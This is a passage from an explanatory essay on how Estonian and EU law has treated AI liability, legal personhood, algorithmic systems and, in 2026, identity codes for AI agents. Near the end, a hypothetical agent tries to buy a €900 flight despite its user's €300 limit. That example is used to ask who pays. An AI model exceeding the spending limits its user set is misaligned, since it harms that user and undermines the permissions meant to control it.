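The taskforce called kratts tools partly because the systems it had looked at, those then in use in the Estonian public sector, helped officials make decisions rather than making decisions themselves. The claim also followed partly from its definition of "kratt" as an application that performs a specific function, since a program that does this for somebody is almost by definition a tool. The taskforce limited the term in this way because AI that could do any task a human can did not exist yet.

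The taskforce also said that a kratt remains a tool however much freedom its user seems to give it. This makes more sense as a decision about how the law should treat machines than as a factual claim, because evidence about how kratts behave could not easily disprove it. Nyman-Metcalf described it in much the same way. Since the late 1990s, Estonia had deliberately treated technology as a tool and fitted it into general legislation.

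Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, have since challenged the description. In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, they argued that AI "has moved from being a tool to becoming an actor" and that the law has not kept pace. The systems they described do far more than check meadows. They compare options, instruct other systems and carry out transactions with little or no human involvement.

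Even if they are right, attribution could still be justified. Employers are often legally responsible for what their employees do at work, even though employees have intentions of their own. The law can hold one party responsible for another's acts because it chose to put the other to work and profit from that work. The taskforce could have defended attribution on this ground without claiming that kratts would remain tools.

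Calling a robot a tool does not rule out a legal status either. Turk and Pild also believed that robots exist to carry out tasks that humans set, yet they proposed the robot-agent. Companies are arguably tools for their owners' purposes too, and they have full legal personality. The taskforce's stronger argument was that a legal status would not solve the liability problem.

### The open letter of 2018

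As the Estonian group started work, a wider campaign against electronic personhood was under way. According to the RENFORCE Blog (2018), Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter in March 2018 asking the European Commission not to create an electronic legal person. Euronews (2018) reported in April that more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics had signed it. UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* put the number at 220.

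The signatories called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". They thought that science fiction had distorted the European Parliament's view of robots, and that giving a robot legal personality could breach human rights law. They also criticised the Parliament's "superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots are and how much they can teach themselves, according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*.

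UP Magazine reported that the signatories also made a more specific legal argument. They said a robot's status could not follow the model of a company, because a company has people behind it who represent and direct it. Like Triniti's similar objection from 2017, this is weak against the robot-agent, which would always have had a registered keeper behind it. Unlike a company's directors, who act for the company, the keeper would have had the robot-agent act on their behalf.

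The Estonian taskforce reached a similar conclusion from a different principle, that users should bear the risk even when a system is unpredictable. This argument did not rely on human rights or require showing that robots were more predictable than the European Parliament thought, so it is easier to defend as AI becomes more capable.

### The European Commission's experts

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent group set up by the European Commission, also concluded that legal personality was unnecessary for the purposes of liability. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, came out on 21 November 2019, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. The group argued that harm from even fully autonomous technology generally comes from risks for which an existing person or company can be held responsible. Where it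 does not, the group preferred new laws aimed at individuals to a new kind of legal person.

They used an autonomous car to explain the problem. If the car itself were liable, somebody would have to give it money or pay for its insurance. If it had too little money, victims would still pursue the person who benefited from it. If it had enough to pay the same compensation that existing liability and insurance rules provide, making it a person would be a formality. This may be what the Estonian taskforce meant by "illusionary legal certainty".

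The Commission's experts were more specific than the Estonians about who should pay. They proposed strict liability for machines that typically cause significant harm, especially those that move around in public spaces, such as delivery and cleaning robots. The "operator", meaning whoever benefits from the machine and controls its risk, would be liable. If both the owner and a company that runs the software remotely fit that description, the one with more control over the risk should pay.

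Under these rules, the visitor with the broken wrist would have a much better chance of compensation. The cleaning robot could well fall under strict liability. If it did not, the experts' view was that an operator who uses a machine in place of a human helper should be liable as if the helper had caused the harm. A human cleaner who swung a heavy machine round a blind corner would be careless, so the centre would have to pay wherever the law makes employers liable for careless staff. Once machines outperform people, courts would compare them with other available machines rather than with people. The experts also wanted to abolish the manufacturer's defence that nobody could have discovered the defect in time.

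The Estonian taskforce saw medical uses as a leading candidate for strict liability. But the Commission's experts thought strict liability might be inappropriate for a surgical robot that stays in the operating theatre, since few people are exposed to it and patients already have contractual protection.

Bertolini and Episcopo, in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, criticised the Commission's experts for ruling out electronic personhood so radically as a way to handle liability. They also warned that dividing technology into high and low risk could create legal uncertainty. That warning applies at least as much to Estonia, where judges would have drawn the line case by case.

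The Commission's experts looked only at liability. They took no position on questions such as whether an AI could sit on a company's board. They noted that an electronic person with its own assets would first need rules on its legal capacity and on how it makes transactions. Turk and Pild had tried to write such rules in 2017.

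## What followed, from the justice ministry's 2020 plan to identity codes for AI agents in 2026

After the taskforce reported, a national action plan for 2019–2021 required the Ministry of Justice to draft the legal amendments needed for AI. On 14 August 2020 the ministry published *Algoritmiliste süsteemide mõjude reguleerimise väljatöötamise kavatsus*, a statement of intent for a new law. Officials nicknamed it the "krati VTK", after the kratt and the Estonian abbreviation for such a statement. It had little in common with the kratt law of 2017, because it dealt with software that makes judgements about people rather than robots that make contracts.

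### A law on algorithms rather than robots

The ministry collected cases from abroad. In Sweden, a system with an error rate of 10 to 15 per cent had stopped payments to 70,000 unemployed people. In Germany, a spelling mistake had ruined the credit rating of a man who had always paid his debts on time. Ordinary rule-following programs can cause this kind of harm without learning anything, so the ministry covered them as well as kratts and borrowed the Council of Europe's term "algorithmic systems" for both.

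It also looked at Estonia's own systems, including one that uses satellite images to check whether farmers have mown their meadows. The ministry thought this was perhaps justifiable, because inspectors would otherwise have to visit the fields. But good aerial photographs would also let the state check whether anyone had planted a forbidden tree, dug a hole or built a terrace, and the ministry questioned whether monitoring on that scale was compatible with human dignity.

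The Ministry of Justice had no data showing that existing systems were violating people's rights on a large scale, but it rejected doing nothing because it wanted to prevent future harm. It considered adding rules to existing laws. The Administrative Procedure Act and the Public Information Act do not bind private companies. The data protection act does not cover equal treatment or data about companies, and the equal treatment act seemed the wrong place for rules on a tool. The ministry therefore chose a separate act.

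One of the better objections to a separate AI law in 2019 was that the issues were too varied for a single statute. The ministry avoided this problem by leaving most of them out and concentrating on fundamental rights.

The outline of the act required everyone who used an algorithmic system to obey the law and treat people equally, among other duties, and set heavier duties only for high-risk systems. In the public sector, high-risk systems were mainly those that profiled people or helped to make decisions with legal consequences for them. In the private sector, they included systems that could endanger life or health, cause considerable damage or have comparable effects on someone's rights.

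A bank that used a program to refuse loans would probably have fallen into the high-risk group. It would have had to write an assessment of the program's effect on fundamental rights, explain to customers beforehand how the program made decisions, and keep the program under human supervision. By supervision the ministry meant risk management and periodic checks that a learning program had not drifted into unlawful behaviour. It did not expect an employee to review every refusal. A public authority would have handled complaints, and the ministry was considering penalties.

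The outline did not give algorithmic systems legal capacity. The ministry also left out civil liability, saying that the subject needed separate analysis and that the EU would probably take it up. The new law therefore would not address the question that had started the Estonian debate, which was who pays when a self-driving car hits someone.

The ministry also took a stricter view of automated official decisions than the 2019 legal study by Kerikmäe and colleagues, which had proposed giving authorities a general power to issue decisions without a human directly taking part. The ministry warned that such a power, if unconditional, could breach the constitution, which allows the state to exercise power only on the basis of law. Permits, benefits, taxes and immigration each raise their own problems and need their own safeguards. The ministry would have allowed an automated decision only where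 the authority had no discretion and a specific statute permitted it.

Several statutes already allowed automated administrative decisions. Since January 2019, for example, the tax authority had been able to register a business for value added tax automatically. The unemployment insurance fund could also register a jobseeker without an official's involvement if the state's databases held all the necessary information.

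### The turn to EU law

The ministry planned to consult on a draft in the first half of 2021 and expected the act to come into force in 2022. But in April 2021 the European Commission proposed its own regulation, the AI Act, and the Estonian government dropped the idea of a general national law.

The 2020 plan helps explain why. In it, the ministry had warned that requirements different from those of other countries could fragment the EU's internal market and make Estonian companies less competitive. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, and the Commission's proposal also reserved its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. A national act would have duplicated much of the proposal, and any differences would have caused the problem the ministry wanted to avoid.

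The taskforce's main liability proposals appear not to have become law either. They would have attributed a kratt's actions to its user and extended criminal law to people who commit crimes through a kratt.

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages. It imposes duties on those who develop and use AI systems, but does not give an injured person a claim for compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove that somebody's carelessness had caused harm through AI. In February 2025 it announced that it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew the proposal later that year. Estonia's Law of Obligations Act therefore still governs claims based on carelessness and strict liability.

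Product liability law is changing more. A revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product. A court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. The court must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and its rules cover only products that reach the market after that date.

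The new rules would help the visitor whose wrist was broken by a self-learning cleaning robot, provided the robot was new enough. The visitor would no longer have to reconstruct exactly what the robot had learned. The rules do not help with claims against the shopping centre rather than the manufacturer, and courts must still decide the taskforce's question of which robots are dangerous enough for strict liability.

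### The plan for AI identity codes

The debate over contracts, the other half of the 2017 discussion, resumed in June 2026. By then people were using AI agents to read their email, compare phone plans and buy plane tickets. According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), published on 17 June, the proposal to give AI agents digital identities came from the Eesti.ai advisory board, whose members include technology entrepreneurs such as the chief executive of the ride-hailing company Bolt. Prime Minister Kristen Michal, who had set up the board, backed the proposal.

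Someone who wants an AI assistant to prepare a tax return may have to let it use their own login, which also gives it access to everything else in the account. The government planned to let people give an agent narrower powers, such as only viewing data, drawing up a payment, or acting within a fixed financial limit. The agent's actions would also leave an auditable record.

*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) gave the clearest account of how identity codes for AI agents might work. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, wrote it in a personal capacity, about a design still under discussion. He started from the personal code, the eleven-digit number that every Estonian resident has. Government registers, banks and pharmacies all identify a person by this same number. The number is not secret and gives no access by itself. To log in or sign, a person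 also needs an ID card or a phone-based equivalent, with its PIN codes.

Estonians already use these codes to delegate. A company's accountant logs in to the tax portal as herself, and the portal has a record of what the company allows her to do. Ilves counted more than 191 separate permissions for tax and customs reporting alone. The portal has no such record for software that does the same work, so the software has to log in as the owner, and the portal cannot tell the software from the owner.

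Under the design Ilves described, a person would request a second code in the same format, probably beginning with 9, which the state would keep in a separate register. The person would attach permissions to that code and let an agent use it. When the agent sent a request to a tax portal, the code would show that the request came from software, whose software it was and what the owner had allowed. The code would belong to the person rather than to any program, so they could change assistants without applying for a new code.

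The portal also needs a way to check all this. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a separate project for these checks, with a budget of €1 million and scheduled to run from May 2026 to April 2028. The agency plans to test it on one complete public service. It wants services to treat reading data, taking action and signing as separate permissions, so an agent allowed to read a person's building records could not automatically apply for a permit. Owners could also withdraw a permission, after which the agent could no longer use it.

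### Whether bots would get "legal rights"

Much of the foreign coverage again made the plan sound more radical than it was. Bloomberg's *Estonia to grant AI bots legal rights with personal ID numbers* reported, citing the prime minister, that the numbers would give bots legal rights and "hold them accountable" for what they did on behalf of others. A former Estonian minister wrote in a national newspaper that the country was preparing to create the first official non-human member of society.

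The government's text does not support either part of Bloomberg's claim. Michal said it must be clear "who is acting on whose behalf with what rights", but the examples that follow are all permissions to do something for somebody else. He also said it must be clear who was ultimately responsible, but he did not say that this would be the agent or anyone else in particular.

Other outlets were more careful. bne IntelliNews' *Estonia plans world's first digital identities for AI agents* (2026) described "limited and clearly defined powers", and ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) closely followed the press release. Gizmodo's *Estonia Is Giving AI Agents ‘Personal Identification Codes’* likened the plan to a tracking system and noted that Michal had not explained when the system would start, how the state would enforce it or which agents it would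 cover.

The government was partly to blame for the confusion, as Kaevats had been in 2017. It promised "digital identities for AI agents" in its own headline, and Michal had called the code an "AI personal identification code" in a post the day before. By October Liina Vahtras, the minister for economic affairs and industry, was explaining that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but would not give agents identities of their own.

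### The draft law and its critics

Vahtras was defending a draft law that was narrower than it had been in the summer. The original plan would have let both people and companies register several agents each, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarised a report by the Estonian public broadcaster. The new draft allowed only individuals to register agents, one each, and the government would see how that worked before going further.

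This leaves out companies, which are among the most obvious users. The accountant in Ilves's example works for a company, which could not get a code for its bookkeeping software. One code per person also limits what an audit can show. If someone used one program for travel and another for banking under the same code, auditors could not tell from the register alone which program had made a mistake.

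Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of comments. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it as written. No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline, although the State Chancellery had.

Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, made the most important technical objection, which was that registering an agent does not make it secure. The agent also needs a way to prove that it is the one its owner authorised, and a way to sign, both about as strong as a person's ID card. If agents' codes are no more secret than the personal codes Ilves described, any program could quote a code that isn't its own. An agent with weak security and broad permissions would then give an attacker easier access to a person's affairs than the person's own login would.

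The objection does not rule out the idea, since the state could add strong authentication, but it does make it important whether codes or checks on agents' authority come first. The Information System Authority's work on those checks runs until spring 2028. Teige (2026), in *Estonia's Code for AI*, reported that the cabinet approved a bill on 12 November to add the code to the Public Information Act. If the Riigikogu passes the bill quickly, people may have codes well before most services can check what an agent is allowed to do.

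### Who would be responsible

An agent's spending limit protects its user only if the seller checks it. Suppose a woman in Tartu lets her agent spend up to €300 on a flight, and it tries to buy a ticket for €900. An airline that checks her permissions will refuse the order, but one that doesn't know about the Estonian code will charge the card whose details she gave the agent. Vahtras had cited agents that buy flights with a customer's card details as a reason for the state to regulate them, but an Estonian register might do little in such cases.

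The dispute over the €900 would then come under ordinary contract law. The airline would argue that she chose to use the agent and gave it her card, while she would argue that she never agreed to that price. The 2019 taskforce's attribution rule would have settled this in the airline's favour, but without such a rule a court would have to decide how to interpret her instructions to the agent. The code would be useful evidence of whose agent placed the order and what she had allowed it to do, but it would not determine who pays.

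### The code compared with the 2017 register

The agent code clearly resembles the register that Turk and Pild proposed for robot-agents. Both link a machine to somebody who has set limits on what it may do, but they differ more in their details.

| | Robot-agent register, 2017 | Agent code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the entry identifies | A particular robot | A person's separate code for use by software |
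| Who can register | The robot's keeper, such as a workshop | Individuals only at first |
| Effect on legal status | The robot gains limited legal capacity | None |
| Where the limits are | In the register itself | In permissions attached to the code |
| Main purpose of a check | To show a seller whether a deal will be valid | To show a service whose agent it is dealing with and what it may do |
| Effect of exceeding the limit | The contract is void unless the keeper approves it | Left to general law |

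The closest match is the financial limit. Michal's example of an agent acting within a monetary limit works in practice much like the pocket-money rule of 2017, but the 2026 plan would not give the agent any legal capacity. This supports the view that the useful part of the robot-agent was the record of its permissions rather than its status.

The older proposal was better in one respect, because Turk and Pild specified what would happen to a contract that exceeded the limit. A supplier who had checked the register would therefore know its legal position. The agent code has no equivalent rule. A bank or a government portal can manage without one because it can block a forbidden action before it happens, but a shop that has already sent the goods needs one.

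### The 2019 objection to a register

The taskforce had rejected a central register as premature and preferred open standards. But within little more than a year, in 2020, the justice ministry (Justiitsministeerium) called registration important, because without a central overview the state could not know which of its systems affected people's rights or how seriously. The ministry had in mind an inventory for supervising AI, whereas the 2017 register was for people doing business with AI.

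The agent code avoids part of the taskforce's objection because it does not list AI systems, so nobody would have to register a program before releasing it or update an entry after each new version. The argument about timing has also weakened, since a register would have had little to record in 2019, but by 2026 ordinary people were giving agents their card details.

The taskforce's preference for open standards has held up better. Euronews' *Estonia creates AI ID codes to govern autonomous agents* (2026) cited research finding that familiar checks, such as a banking app's multi-factor login, cannot govern agents that "act, decide and transact at machine speed". Estonia can replace those checks in its own portals, where every service already uses the same personal codes. A foreign airline could apply the woman's €300 limit only if its software recognised an Estonian code and read the permissions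 attached to it, which would require a standard that both countries use.
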